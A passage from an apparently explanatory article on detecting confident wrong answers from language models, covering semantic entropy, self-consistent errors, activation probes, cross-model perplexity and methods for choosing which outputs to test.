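| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

The instruction-tuned model had a larger share of confident errors on both sets of questions when confidence was measured by semantic entropy, but the results were mixed with first-token probability. This pattern would be expected if the extra training mostly made the model's sampled answers more alike, but the evidence comes from only one model, and instruction tuning doesn't always involve reinforcement learning.

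Neither part of the theory explains errors on questions the model can answer. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of false answers, including mistakes in the training text and unfamiliar questions. When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a misconception repeated on many web pages seems a more likely cause than a birthday that appears once in the training text.

### Errors that repeated sampling doesn't reveal

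In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what they call self-consistent errors. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which sampling misses, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. It isn't clear whether this trend continues in the leading commercial models of 2026, which are probably much larger and have had more reinforcement learning.

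Tan and colleagues then compared ways of telling wrong answers from right ones. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over four models and both sets of questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
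| Probes of two models' activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all agreed. Nearly all of these errors therefore have a semantic entropy of zero, while some correct answers have more. The token probabilities are better evidence because they were not used directly in the selection, and they too were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing these errors from correct answers.

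A single probe reached 0.81, so the activations contain information about these errors that the usual output scores don't use. That result depends on training with labelled answers from the same set of questions. When the researchers trained the probe on one set and tested it on the other, its average fell to about 0.75.

### Asking a second model

The improvement from the second probe suggests that different models make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *HACK* similarly found little overlap between the errors of its three base models when it compared each pair on questions that both could answer. Disagreement between models could therefore reveal most of these errors, a larger share than in the earlier example, where two classifiers had 70% of their confident errors in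 common.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, test a cheap way to measure disagreement. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it and computes how probable it finds each token. If $q_t$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $t$, the score is

$$CMP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q_t\right)$$

This quantity is called cross-model perplexity. If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If it gives both 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. Computing the score requires no labels, and the second model doesn't have to write its own answer.

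Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the answering model's own entropy. The difference was largest for OLMo-3-7B, whose own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. When Qwen2.5-7B was used to compute the perplexity of OLMo's answers, the AUROC was 0.90.

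The method fails when the second model lacks the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. The second model may also assign a low probability to a correct answer because of its wording.

Another option, which takes more compute, is to have the second model answer the question itself and check whether the two answers match. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The second model was often much better at these problems, which helps to explain the result. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of them and the smallest Llama model 37%, so when they disagreed, the Llama model was usually wrong. Someone testing the strongest available model has no stronger model to compare it with, and Gorbett and Jana didn't test pairs in which the second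 model was clearly weaker.

### Choosing what to test

Most research on test selection still uses models that output a class. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated earlier experiments with 17 language models trained to classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Uncertainty scores were good at finding failures early, and scores based on internal representations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. Similarly, adding distance from the training data improved DeepEST's accuracy estimates for image classifiers. In the code experiments, however, the best method varied considerably between tasks and models. The study excluded code generation because its output is a sequence rather than a single label, so the usual scores don't apply directly.

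For generated text, much of the work aims to estimate a model's performance with few labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation that Kossen and colleagues' active testing needs. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to generated answers and tests it on four benchmarks with 70 labels each. Neyman allocation is designed to make the estimate precise, not to find as many faults as possible. It gives each group of inputs labels in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For the overconfident network with 10,000 inputs, it produces the split of 267 uncertain and 733 confident inputs that gave the most precise estimate.

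*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) selects varied inputs instead of uncertain ones. The method works best with a distance based on file compression, which treats two texts as similar if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. On 46 prompt templates, this kind of selection found more failures within a limited testing budget. As with classifiers, variety alone doesn't indicate which confident answers are wrong.

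*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for failures that are hidden because they are rare. A model that gives a harmful reply to a prompt 10% of the time will produce five harmless replies in a row 59% of the time. The study took prompts that had produced no failures in five attempts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and ranked them by their text and their similarity to other prompts. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with 10% for random selection. More samples will eventually reveal these rare failures, but not a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

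### How far the comparison with classifiers holds

Scores that use only the output have the same limit in language models as in classifiers, because semantic entropy is the same for any two questions that each get ten identical answers. The remedies for classifiers, including random audits of confident answers, also apply to language models.

The comparison is weaker on what counts as a fault. A classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time, but a language model may answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly once. A tester can judge the greedy answer, as Tan and colleagues do, or measure how often sampled answers are wrong. These definitions can give different results, since a model whose greedy answer is correct may still give many users a wrong one. The surrounding text can also change the answer. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, a new introduction turned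 a correct answer into a wrong one, so labelling a question once doesn't establish whether the model can answer it.

Semantic grouping handles different wordings of one answer, but not different answers that are all correct. Suppose a model answers June Lockhart in half its samples and Molly Parker in the other half, and both are correct. The semantic entropy is 0.69, and half the answers still count as faults if the reference lists only one name. Accepting either name would solve this case, much as testers can accept two labels for an ambiguous photograph. This is harder to do for an essay or a computer program, because nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance.

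A long answer can also be partly right. If a biography contains 20 statements and one is false, a tester who counts any falsehood as an error will treat it the same as a biography with 15 false statements. A single uncertainty score for the whole text may also miss the false statement. For example, if 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the geometric mean of all 20 is still 0.85.

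Labels are also less reliable because free text is hard to check. Tan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers matched the reference, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such judges sometimes accept wrong answers. If the judge has learned the same misconception as the tested model, it may mark a confident error as correct. The tester then misses the fault even after selecting and labelling the right question.
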